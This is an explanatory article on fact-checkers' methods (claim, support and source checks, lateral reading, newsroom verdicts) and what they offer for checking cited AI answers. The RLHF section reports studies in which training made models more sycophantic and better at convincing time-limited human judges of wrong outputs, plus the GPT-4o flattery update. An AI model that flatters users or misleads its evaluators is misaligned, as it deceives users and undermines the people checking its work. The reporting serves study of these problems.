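# How professional fact-checkers verify claims and sources, and what their methods offer for checking AI answers

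## What has to be verified in an AI answer, and who verifies it

Fact-checking means finding out whether a factual statement is true and whether its source deserves trust. News organisations employ fact-checkers, who have developed routines for this work. AI systems now produce text that needs the same checking. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and search engines such as Google, answer a question with a few sentences of prose and link to web pages as evidence. Google's version, the AI Overview, appears at the top of the results page.

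Here is a short answer of this kind:

> Bob Marley's former home in Kingston, Jamaica, has been a museum since 1987. His daughter Cedella has visited it and posted photographs afterwards.

The date links to the museum's Wikipedia page, and the sentence about the visit links to Cedella Marley's Facebook page. The wording is invented, but a real AI Overview gave that date, and its links included both pages. The New York Times examined it in an article that The Star reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

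A claim is a statement that someone can check separately from the rest. The claim check tests whether it is true, and applies to every sentence, including the one without a link. Here the year is wrong, because the museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening a day later. The support check tests whether the cited page says what the answer says it does. Wikipedia's page gave both 1986 and 1987, so it both supports and contradicts the answer. The source check tests whether the page can be trusted on the matter in hand. A newspaper report from the following day can settle the opening date, which an encyclopedia entry with two dates cannot do, however reliable it is elsewhere. Cedella Marley's own page is a good source for her visit, but that is little indication of how far to trust it on other subjects.

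An answer can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. Suppose the answer had given the right date and linked it to Cedella Marley's Facebook page. The claim would be true, and a daughter is a reasonable source on the history of her father's house. But her page had only photographs and no opening date, so the link would not support the answer.

Correct AI answers often include claims that their cited sources do not support. Oumi, an AI company, tested AI Overviews for the Times on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that across 1,609 questions, 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but 52% combined the right answer with at least one claim that the cited text did not support. Oumi sells tools for building the kind of checker it used, and Google objected that SimpleQA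 contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

An answer fails only the source check when it takes a true statement from a page that nobody should rely on. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, deliberately wrote such a page. His blog post ranked the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, put him first, and cited a South Dakota championship that he had made up. A day later, Google was repeating the championship as fact. If an answer cited the post only for the statement that Germain is a tech journalist, the statement would be true and the post would contain it, but the answer would be right by luck, because it could just as easily have taken the made-up championship from the same page.

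A well-written answer can still cite bad sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five experts reviewed answers from a University of Iceland service on the European Union before its relaunch. They scored each answer and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. How fluent an answer was and how well it fitted the question did not predict whether its sources were sound.

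Finally, an answer can pass the support and source checks but fail the claim check, because a respectable page can carry a mistake. A Popular Science guide to AI search reports that in a May 2026 study, 11% of Google's AI Overview "results" lacked support in their citations. An AI answer that repeated this with a link to the magazine would pass the support check, and most people would pass an established science magazine on the source check. The magazine's quotation from the researchers identifies the study as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), where the 11% is a share of individual claims. Counted by overview, the result looks much worse, since only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. The magazine also applied the quotation, which is about an error that readers of the summary alone cannot detect, to the full 11%, although the researchers wrote it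 about the 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts. Finding these mistakes requires tracing upstream, which means following a claim through the pages that repeat it to the document, dataset or person it came from.

### How often AI Overviews fail

The study that Popular Science garbled is also one of the largest measurements of its kind. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 searches taken from its lists of trending queries, and 7,583 of them returned an AI Overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages that the researchers could collect. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed:

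- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through the ticket seller AXS, which none of its sources named.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. An overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

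Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their own differences, agreed with 98. A larger source of doubt is that the researchers did not collect some of the cited pages, mainly those on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the count, because the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

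The 11% is the share of claims that the cited pages did not support, and some of those claims may well be true. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that could be scored, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but their health sample was just 74 overviews from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed questions from a medical benchmark and a different program as judge. That program was stricter than human readers, but the 56.7% has already been corrected for this. Differences in the questions and in the standard of support probably explain much of the gap, but neither study can show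 how much.

The health audit suggests that checking whether sources support an answer cannot replace checking whether the answer is accurate and complete. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews for accuracy and completeness, using criteria that physicians had written for each question. These scores had no relation to the share of an overview's statements that its sources supported (a rank correlation of .01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, 40.4% against 39.2% of the available points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. The parent can conclude from the failed support check that the instruction came from somewhere else, but she would have to check separately whether it is good advice.

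### Fact-checkers and raters

In these studies, programs did most of the checking and people inspected samples. Fact-checkers and raters do such work by hand. Fact-checkers are journalists who verify claims, either before a text is published or after a public figure has made the claims or they have appeared in a post. They clear a passage for publication or publish a finding about it, and their employer is publicly responsible for the result. Raters are paid to judge AI answers. They typically read a question with one or two answers, then give a score or pick the better answer, and the developer uses their judgments to train or compare models. The two jobs sometimes overlap, as when the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess AI assistants' answers about the news.

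A published fact-check normally includes its reasons, whereas a bare preference between two AI answers records only which one the rater chose. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the rater may not know why they chose it. A developer who receives a vote for answer A cannot tell whether the rater opened the links or just liked the tone.

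The vote nevertheless shapes the model, most often through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer uses their choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. In the standard version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more certain preference. The developer then adjusts the AI model so that its answers get higher scores, including answers that no rater will see. Random slips by raters tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction does not. If they favour answers with many links and never open them, the reward model gives such answers higher scores, and training rewards the AI model for adding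 links. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses flattery mathematically. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences, a systematic preference for answers that agree with the user carries over into the reward, and under conditions that the paper derives, training makes the model agree more than it did before.

*Search Arena* (2025) reports on how people chose between answers from AI systems with web search. Citations that supported a claim were associated with a higher chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.29), but so were irrelevant citations, to almost the same degree (0.27). Citations that contradicted a claim had no significant effect. A model judged by these votes would therefore gain nearly as much from an irrelevant link as from one that supports the claim.

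Hou and colleagues found a different pattern among experts. They analysed 12,249 choices between cited answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. An answer with more citations than its rival was less likely to be chosen, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, while a wider spread of sources raised its chances by 1.8 points. Human judges therefore do not always prefer more citations. It is unclear whether the pattern differed because of the judges' expertise, their access to the sources or the kind of question, and the researchers may not have opened the sources.

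The time available for checking also affects how easily a wrong answer gets through. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test. Those models are two years old, and the size of the effect may differ today, but the same incentive exists wherever models are rewarded for winning the approval of judges who have little time.

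Feedback from ordinary users can also be skewed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. According to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

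A rater with ten minutes to check two answers full of links has to decide how to use the time, and much depends on how the rater reads an unfamiliar page. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its own content, design and references. A vertical reader of Germain's post would have judged it by its ranking and the championship it named, all of which Germain had written himself. Lateral reading means leaving the page after a first look and using other sites to find out who is behind it and whether it can be trusted. A lateral reader would have looked for an independent report of the championship before believing the post's claims about the winner.

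Lateral reading, the habit that set fact-checkers apart in a Stanford study, works for the source check and often for the claim check. For the support check, the rater still has to open the cited page and find the passage, because no other site can show whether the page contains the statement.

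## How newsrooms check a text or a public claim

Magazine fact-checkers correct or cut errors before publication, while those who check political claims and viral posts publish the error along with the correction. Graves (2013) describes American political fact-checkers in *Deciding What's True*. He sat in on their training sessions and editorial meetings and, according to Poynter (2016), wrote a few fact-checks himself.

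### Checking an article before publication

American magazines set up checking departments in the 1920s and 1930s. Brooke Borel's handbook *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking* calls their line-by-line routine the magazine model. For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations, including several who check articles this way.

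The checker begins by marking every statement that could be wrong. Most lines contain more than one, since the spelling of a name counts, and so does any claim that something happened. The checkers in these interviews did not check the writer's own opinions or quotations from reputable experts, though they did check whether the context around an opinion was right.

Some statements are too vague to check. One checker argued at length with a writer over the claim that America is more divided today than ever, because she could not think of a source that would settle it. In such cases, a checker can ask the writer for a narrower claim, such as the result of a particular survey over particular years, or push to have the line cut. A narrower claim keeps the writer's point but takes time to find and check.

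The writer hands over the source material with the draft. Checkers want primary sources, meaning documents, data or people with a direct connection to the matter. If the writer hasn't supplied any, the checker looks for them, such as a death certificate or house deed, and also consults established news outlets, academic journals and experts. If the writer's source looks unreliable, the checker usually finds three or four others.

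Working from the writer's notes is quick and shows where each statement came from, but it is only a support check. For the claim check, the checker has to go back to the documents and people herself. Deciding how far to check is a particular problem with quotations. Graves notes that daily newspapers generally check only that the speaker said the words, whereas long magazine articles sometimes get a check of whether the words are true.

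Checkers also have to decide what to do first. Most of the checkers Juneja and Mitra interviewed start by reading the whole article for its central ideas, since an error there would cast doubt on everything else. One who works to tight deadlines then starts on tasks that depend on other people, such as requesting government records. Another, who has more time, begins with the statements she knows are wrong, then checks those she thinks are right, and finally checks all the dates and names.

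The checker sends questions and proposed changes back to the writer. One checker copies each claim into its own row of a spreadsheet and colours it as pending, verified or incorrect. She sends her queries in daily batches so that the writer does not get them all just before the deadline. Another marks up the draft and adds comments with the sources. Both keep a kind of evidence log, a written record of what the checker searched, opened and relied on. Before signing off, an editor can use it to see which lines have a source and which still need to be changed or cut.

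### The Relotius fabrications

All this assumes that the writer's material is real. The German news weekly Der Spiegel has one of the largest checking departments in the world, yet for years it printed articles that Claas Relotius, one of its most decorated reporters, had partly or largely made up. The magazine disclosed the fraud in December 2018.

His colleague Juan Moreno uncovered it. The two had written an article together about the US-Mexico border, for which Relotius supplied scenes with an armed militia in Arizona. Moreno doubted those scenes, but at first his editors believed Relotius. Moreno then went to the United States and found two of the men Relotius claimed to have been with. Both said they had never met Relotius.

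In the same month, two residents of Fergus Falls, Minnesota, published a list of errors in Relotius's 2017 article about their town. He got the population right, but he invented a sign telling Mexicans to keep out and wrote that Donald Trump had won 70.4% of the local vote, when the real figure was 62.6%.

Der Spiegel appointed two of its own journalists and one outsider to investigate the fraud. In May 2019, they reported that they had found no evidence that anyone else at the magazine had known of it. The checking department could compare an article with archives and published data, but it could not tell whether a reporter had met someone or heard what he quoted, so it relied on his word.

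Anyone could have caught the wrong vote share by looking up the real figure. But most of the invented material had no public record to contradict it, so a checker would have had to phone the people in the story or ask Relotius for recordings and contact details.

### Choosing a public claim to check

Fact-checkers who work on public claims have no draft to go through, so they first have to decide what to check. For *True or False* (2022), Micallef, Armacost and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries. One, in Argentina, said nobody could manage the 300 or more requests readers might send in a day.

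To be checked, a claim has to be a matter of fact. Graves watched an editor at FactCheck.org, a nonprofit site based at the University of Pennsylvania, teach this to interns using the transcript of a television interview. Mitt Romney, then a Republican presidential hopeful, had said that billions of dollars would have been saved if American carmakers had gone into bankruptcy sooner in 2009. The editor skipped this claim as an opinion, but accepted Romney's next one, that President Obama had promised to keep unemployment below 8%, as easy to check.

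Fact-checkers draw this line in different places. PolitiFact, which rates claims from True to Pants on Fire, rated Donald Trump's statement that he had stopped six wars "mostly false." A critic at AEI, an American think tank, objected that nobody can show what would have happened without him, so the rating is just an opinion about the evidence. The same could be said of Romney's billions. A newsroom that skips such claims avoids the objection but leaves some prominent claims unexamined. A fact-checker can still check parts of them, such as whether there were six wars and whether the fighting had stopped.

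The claim must also be worth the time. The editors whom Juneja and Mitra interviewed consider how many people a claim has reached or could mislead, and how much harm it could do. If a false post has hardly spread, they leave it alone, because a fact-check might give it its first real audience. But a fact-checker in Kazakhstan told Micallef and colleagues that his organisation had realised some claims matter a great deal before they have spread widely. PolitiFact's staff imagine a middle-income American far from Washington, whom they call Mabel, and ask whether she would wonder if the statement was true. Both PolitiFact and FactCheck.org try to be lenient about slips of the tongue.

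Newsrooms differ over what to do when a claim turns out to be true. When Graves studied FactCheck.org, its reporters normally dropped such claims because writing them up would take time from the false ones. PolitiFact published the result either way, reasoning that reporting only falsehoods distorts the picture of politics. Even at PolitiFact, Graves found it tempting to pick claims he expected to be false, and to behave "more like a policeman than a scientist".

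This preference has a large effect on the published verdicts. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports on 115,952 claims rated by 39 organisations. Only 8% were rated true, or 11% including those rated mostly true. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1%. By comparison, Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, judged 51.4% of the posts people asked it about to be true, excluding those it called neither true nor false. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, and people ask it about different things than fact-checkers choose to check. But the gap is a reason not to treat the share of a politician's checked claims that were rated false as the share of all their claims that are false.

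### Fixing the wording and asking the speaker

The fact-checker next writes down the exact claim, which PolitiFact calls the ruling statement. It is usually a short verbatim quotation, and the rest of the check is about whether those words are true. When a long post contains several claims, checking only one keeps the result clear. Juneja and Mitra found that fact-checkers working with Facebook did this for the posts it sent them. A longer fact-check article can cover several claims.

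Fact-checkers save a copy of the post at this stage because people often delete a false claim once someone has checked it. An American fact-checker told Micallef and colleagues that she wanted a video or audio recording of a spoken claim, and that a transcript or news article was not enough.

Most of the fact-checkers in that study also thought it essential to contact whoever had made the claim. The speaker may have evidence that nobody else knows about, or may have meant something else. PolitiFact once checked a figure for gun deaths "at home" from the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Garry Trudeau, who draws it, explained by email that he meant deaths in the United States, not in people's houses. A fact-checker who assumed he meant houses would have compared his number with the wrong statistic.

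A reply can take days, however, and some officials avoid journalists who ask awkward questions. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), founded in 2015 to promote common standards, asks organisations that sign its code of principles to try to reach the speaker where possible. They do not have to delay a check because nobody answers.

Before starting on the evidence, a fact-checker can look for earlier checks of the same claim. False claims about vaccines keep coming back, and a British fact-checker described reusing material from earlier reports to answer them. Some fact-checkers save time by linking to another organisation's report and consulting one expert instead of several. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, many read reliable checks from abroad and then repeated the whole check, because local figures could differ and their readers did not know the foreign experts. Micallef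 and colleagues regard some of this repetition as a waste of scarce effort. Repeating the work does make a newsroom less likely to copy another's mistake.

### Tracing upstream

A claim often reaches the fact-checker without its source. A fact-checker in Kazakhstan described checking a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked Hong Kong's police the sixth most reliable in the world in 2019. He first had to find out which think tank this was and whether it existed. It might have been an ordinary company registered in Canada, or someone on Twitter might have made it up. If it was real, he had to check whether it was a reliable source. Then he needed the study to see how many countries it covered and what it had measured.

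Fact-checkers also trace where pictures and videos came from. A Greek fact-checker gave the example of a photograph said to show Turkish soldiers crossing the Greek border. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, might show that it was five years old or came from Cameroon. Comments under a post sometimes help too. One of Juneja and Mitra's interviewees found the full version of a shortened video through a link in a comment.

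Fact-checkers went to unusual lengths to check the rumour that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. During the 2008 election, his campaign released a digital copy of his Hawaiian birth certificate, and people immediately questioned it. PolitiFact emailed the copy to Hawaii's health department, which confirmed that it was valid. PolitiFact also compared it with the certificate of a colleague born in Hawaii. Two FactCheck.org employees then went to the campaign's offices in Chicago, felt the raised seal on the paper certificate and published detailed photographs of it. Other fact-checkers had good reason to cite this visit for years, as they did, because FactCheck.org had seen the original and shown it to readers.

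Most claims do not justify a trip, so fact-checkers must decide when a secondary source, such as a news report, will do. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers on five continents for *Show Me the Work* (2025). A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because the media add their own interpretation, and a Polish fact-checker would go to the migration authorities for migration figures. Juneja and Mitra's interviewees were less strict and counted established news outlets among their authoritative sources. The IFCN's code falls in between, calling for primary sources where suitable ones exist and an explanation when a fact-checker uses a secondary source instead.

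The source a fact-checker needs depends on what it has to prove. In 2011 Haley Barbour, the governor of Mississippi, said that the economy had lost seven million jobs in two years under Obama. FactCheck.org linked to a New York Times report and a transcript to show that he had said this. Neither could show that the number was right, so the site checked it against government employment statistics, which showed losses of less than half Barbour's figure.

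### Data and experts

Fact-checkers can use official figures to settle a claim like Barbour's in minutes, provided the figures measure what the claim is about. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation told Warren and colleagues that he checks whether a dataset covers the right period and answers the question. He also looks at how its authors collected the data and whether anyone has criticised their methods.

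Some claims can't be checked against an existing figure. Joe Biden, then vice-president, said closing the Amtrak railway line in the northeastern United States would require seven more lanes on the I-95 motorway. To check this, PolitiFact had to estimate how many passengers would drive instead of flying or taking a bus, and how traffic varied over the day. It concluded one extra lane in each direction might be enough, and rated the claim Barely True (a label since renamed Mostly False). The rating depends on these estimates, so readers need to see them to judge it.

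Fact-checkers turn to experts when they cannot assess the evidence themselves. The AEI critic says this is often just an appeal to authority, and cites a FactCheck.org article that relied on one named economist and vague references to others. That kind of sourcing deserves the criticism. Many fact-checkers try to avoid the problem by asking several experts with different views and seeing where they agree. An expert can also point to a study or explain a method, which the fact-checker can then check independently.

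When official bodies or experts disagree, a fact-checker may have no accepted authority to check a claim against. In a later article, *Anatomy of a fact check*, Graves argues that verification then depends on how well the available facts fit together. PolitiFact reasoned this way at the end of its first long article on Obama's birthplace. It conceded that a conspiracy was possible, but pointed out that a vast network of people and government agencies would have had to lie for decades.

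### Agreeing on a verdict

A reporter who has spent days on a claim may have become attached to one answer, so most newsrooms bring in other people before they publish. PolitiFact has a formal vote, which WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* describes. The reporter and an editor go over the report and agree on a rating. The editor then takes it to two more editors, and the group discusses four questions:

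- Is the statement literally true?
- Is there another way to read it?
- Did the speaker provide evidence, and did it prove the statement?
- How has PolitiFact handled similar statements before?

The three editors vote, and two votes decide. They may change the rating the reporter suggested. Asking about earlier ratings should make the verdicts more consistent, but it could also lead editors to repeat an old mistake.

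One Polish organisation publishes an article only when everyone on the team agrees. A fact-checker there told Warren and colleagues that this reduces bias because the team members have different points of view. A majority vote is faster, and one person cannot block it. In small organisations the whole team usually decides the rating, while in larger ones the editors tend to assign it.

Fact-checkers also choose whether to give a verdict as a label or in sentences. Readers understand a label such as "half true" at once, but they can't tell from it which part of the claim is true. Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy write their verdicts as one or more sentences, which can state exactly what is wrong. The Polish director, who preferred sentences, admitted that the choice of words can push readers towards a conclusion.

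Sometimes the evidence is not good enough for any verdict. This often happens with claims about national security. One example Graves heard from fact-checkers was whether al-Qaeda had more members in Pakistan than in Afghanistan. PolitiFact once extensively researched whether Obama's campaign had hidden his real position on a trade agreement, but a senior editor stopped the article because the reporter did not have proof. The editor who told trainees this story was proud of it.

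A newsroom that cannot reach a verdict can drop the claim or publish what it found without a rating. Several fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study had abandoned claims for lack of information. Others published anyway, since readers may want to know that nobody has good evidence for something they keep hearing. Micallef and colleagues found that when an unverifiable claim matters to readers, fact-checkers explain what they tried and why it failed. Otherwise, they keep their notes in case better evidence turns up.

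### Publishing the sources and correcting mistakes

Juneja and Mitra describe two or three rounds of editing, each by a different person, before a fact-check is published. In the first round, the editor checks whether the evidence answers the claim and sends the article back if it does not. Editors also make sure that the links work.

The published article gives the claim, the verdict and the sources. All ten fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study wanted readers to be able to repeat their work, and some avoided software that readers would have to pay for. PolitiFact lists its sources with each article and does not use off-the-record statements, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers*. The off-the-record rule excludes some informed people who will not speak publicly, but readers never have to trust an unnamed source.

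Even a careful article mostly leaves out failed searches and dead ends. Fact-checkers told Warren and colleagues that research can be chaotic, and that they turn it into a clear sequence of steps for the reader. A colleague who wants to know whether the fact-checker looked for opposing evidence therefore needs the evidence log as well as the article.

If fact-checkers find that a claim is false, they ask the person or organisation that made it to correct it. They also have to correct their own mistakes, and the IFCN's code requires an open corrections policy.

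### How long a check takes

A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan told Micallef and colleagues that most checks take two or three days, though the easiest take an hour and a very difficult one can take a month or more. Others in the study checked a couple of claims a day. These are the fact-checkers' own estimates, but Graves's examples fall in the same range. The article on Biden's motorway lanes took a day and a half. PolitiFact spent two weeks checking Republican presidential candidate Herman Cain's claim that he had rescued the restaurant chain Godfather's Pizza, and cited more than 30 sources. Fact-checkers can spend much of the time waiting for officials and busy experts to reply.

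### How many fact-checkers there are

The profession is small. Juneja and Mitra cite a Duke Reporters' Lab count of about 188 active fact-checking projects in 60 countries in 2019. Warren and colleagues report 439 in 111 countries by May 2024, but growth had stalled in the preceding years and the number fell in 2024. These counts cover projects that check public claims, so they leave out most people who check articles for magazines. Many projects have few staff. PolitiFact, one of the best known, listed 14 full-time employees in its application to the IFCN (2020).

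Many of these projects came to depend on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which paid them to check posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and rate one another's. The decision did not end its partnerships in other countries. American fact-checkers lost income and a supply of claims to check, because Facebook had been sending its partners suspicious posts that were attracting attention. The count of 439 predates this decision, so it does not show how many projects have since closed or cut staff.

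## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged the same websites

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites to see whether fact-checkers are better than other educated people at judging a page they have never seen. Sam Wineburg is a professor of education at Stanford University, and Sarah McGrew was a doctoral student there.

The participants were ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten historians with doctorates and teaching posts at colleges and universities, and 25 first-year students at Stanford, which rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. Wineburg told Stanford News in *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (2017) that he had expected all three groups to be good at judging websites. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called that assumption absurd. If Downes is right,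 the historians' and students' results are less surprising, but the comparison with fact-checkers still holds.

Each participant worked on a laptop and could open any page on the internet. The researchers asked them to work as they normally would while thinking aloud, and recorded the screen. Each session had six tasks and took about 45 minutes. The paper covers three tasks in detail: comparing the websites of two paediatricians' organisations, finding out who was behind a website about the minimum wage, and finding out who had paid for a lawsuit.

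| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: mean score for the splinter group's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Task 1: mean score for the main organisation's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Task 2: mean score before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Task 2: share who identified the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Task 2: mean time to identify it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
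| Task 3: mean score (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Task 3: mean time to name the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

### Two paediatricians' organisations

In the first task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other was on the website of the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 because the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. The College has an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee, and its position statements oppose homosexuality. Its article advised schools not to focus anti-bullying programmes on any particular group of pupils.

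A specific and correct description of an organisation earned two points, and a vague or undecided one earned one. A wrong conclusion, such as treating the two organisations as equally trustworthy, earned nothing. All ten fact-checkers got full marks for both sites and preferred the Academy's. Five historians would not choose between them. Of the 25 students, 60% thought the College's site was more reliable, and only three worked out how the organisations' positions differed.

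Checker C spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He opened its Wikipedia entry, which described it as a socially conservative association founded in protest at the Academy's position on adoption. After a minute and 20 seconds he went back to the article and stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out". He now took it as a coded reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour, and said he would never have known this from the article alone. He reached his verdict in under two minutes.

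Fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Historians averaged 88 seconds, and two of them never left. Nine of the 25 students never left, and the other 16 averaged 100 seconds.

The College published its statements on homosexuality, abortion and corporal punishment on the same website as the article, so a vertical reader could have found them. One historian came close. He opened the site's resources page, saw a link to the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family, and guessed that the College had a religious agenda. But most of the students who clicked away from the article followed whatever interested them and learned little about who had published it.

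### Who was behind minimumwage.com

In the second task, participants could not find the full answer without leaving the site. An article on Minimumwage.com argued that if the United States raised wages to Danish levels, food would cost more and jobs would be harder to find. The site's "About" page named the Employment Policies Institute as its parent and described the institute's research as nonpartisan. Neither organisation disclosed on its website that both had been created by Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Those businesses employ many low-paid workers and so have an interest in keeping the minimum wage down.

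Participants had five minutes. Anyone who had not reached the institute's website by then got a hint that someone else was paying for minimumwage.com and then had up to three more minutes to find out who.

The paper follows one fact-checker, Checker A, almost second by second:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page and found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, gave its home page three seconds and went to "About Us". It described a nonprofit organisation that studied public policy. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said.
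3. A little over half a minute into the task, she searched Google for the institute's name. She read the short extracts under the results, skipped the first four and chose the entry in SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations.
4. The entry described the institute as one of several front groups set up by a public relations firm. She scrolled down to a quotation from a New York Times reporter, who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office.
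5. After a minute and 27 seconds, she followed the link for that quotation to a National Public Radio story. She did not read the story through, but searched the page for the institute's name to see whether it supported what SourceWatch had written.
6. A little over two minutes in, she concluded that the institute was not a legitimate organisation and that the people working there were employees of the public relations firm. Only then did she go back to minimumwage.com.

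Checker A used both "About" pages only to find out what to search for. In step 5 she traced the claim from a wiki back to the reporter who had been there, which also served as a support check on the wiki. Her verdict was about the source. She barely read the original article, so she learned nothing about whether higher wages lead to job losses.

The other fact-checkers worked similarly, visiting six sites on average before reaching a conclusion. They got to the institute in 51 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 40 seconds for historians and 5 minutes 18 seconds for students. Six historians and 80% of the students needed the hint. All the fact-checkers went on to identify Berman or his firm, as did six historians and 40% of the students. The mean times for this step include only the people who succeeded, so they understate the fact-checkers' lead.

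### Who paid for a lawsuit

Participants began the third task by reading a printed news report about nine pupils who had sued California over its rules on teacher tenure. The case, *Vergara v. California*, had cost more than a million dollars, and participants had five minutes to find out who had paid, which was not mentioned in the report. The money came from David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the organisation Students Matter.

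On this task, the students were the fastest and the fact-checkers the slowest. Scores depended on both finding the name and verifying it. Participants who gave Welch's name based on one questionable source got one point out of four. Those who relied on an established news outlet got three, and full marks required a second source. The students' average of 2.3 therefore does not mean that most of them were wrong.

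Student 17 found Welch's name in 34 seconds on vergaratrial.com, a site run by a teachers' union that opposed the lawsuit, and accepted it without commenting on who ran the site. Checker D took 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 of them scanning the results page, where she passed over three results connected with Students Matter, the union's site and an organisation she did not recognise. She opened Wikipedia and articles from three news organisations in separate tabs. She used Wikipedia's table of contents to jump to the section on the people involved in the case, found Welch there, and confirmed his role by searching a Washington Post article for his name.

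Both answers were right. But the union's motive for publicising a rich opponent's role could also have led it to exaggerate that role, and Student 17 would not have noticed. The extra 16 seconds Checker D spent protected her against such an exaggeration.

The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker for this task than for the other two. Wineburg and McGrew report a significant gap between fact-checkers and students (p = .016), but not between fact-checkers and historians. The test statistic they give for the overall comparison, H = 27.5, is identical to the one for the College's site in the first task, which is probably a copying error. The means and standard deviations in the paper suggest a value of about 6, which would be barely significant.

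### Why the fact-checkers did better

Wineburg and McGrew think the main reason for the difference is a habit they call taking bearings, or finding out what kind of source one has landed on before reading it closely. They borrowed the term from hikers, who use a compass to find their direction before crossing unfamiliar country. On the paediatricians' sites, fact-checkers took bearings every time before reaching a verdict, historians about a quarter of the time and students hardly ever. Lateral reading is the usual way to take bearings on the web.

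Fact-checkers also chose more carefully which results to open. The researchers call this click restraint, and Checker D showed it by spending 20 seconds on the results page. Fact-checkers often scanned the whole first page of results, and sometimes the second and third, before clicking on anything. They knew that website owners use keywords and other techniques to push their pages up the list, so the top result is not necessarily the best. Students often clicked on the first results and rarely explained why.

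A list of results is useful only to someone who recognises the sources on it. The fact-checkers knew, for example, that Daily Kos is liberal and the Daily Caller is conservative. They also knew that nonprofit status does not make an organisation impartial, so the institute's description of itself did not impress Checker A.

The fact-checkers were also better at searching. About a minute into the second task, Historian K tried to read laterally by opening a new tab to look up minimumwage.com. But she typed only the site's name, with a space after "minimum", so every result on the page came from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" and got another page of useless results, then gave up and went back to the site to judge its research for herself. According to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, people who search with words taken from a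 misleading article are easily led to more misinformation.

The last explanation is that fact-checkers could lose their jobs over a mistake, which Wineburg and McGrew think made them more alert to deception. The chief fact-checker at a national publication told the two researchers that she warns her staff against hubris above all. The historians and Stanford students also had reason to avoid looking foolish in front of researchers, but their work had not taught them to expect a professional-looking website to be a front.

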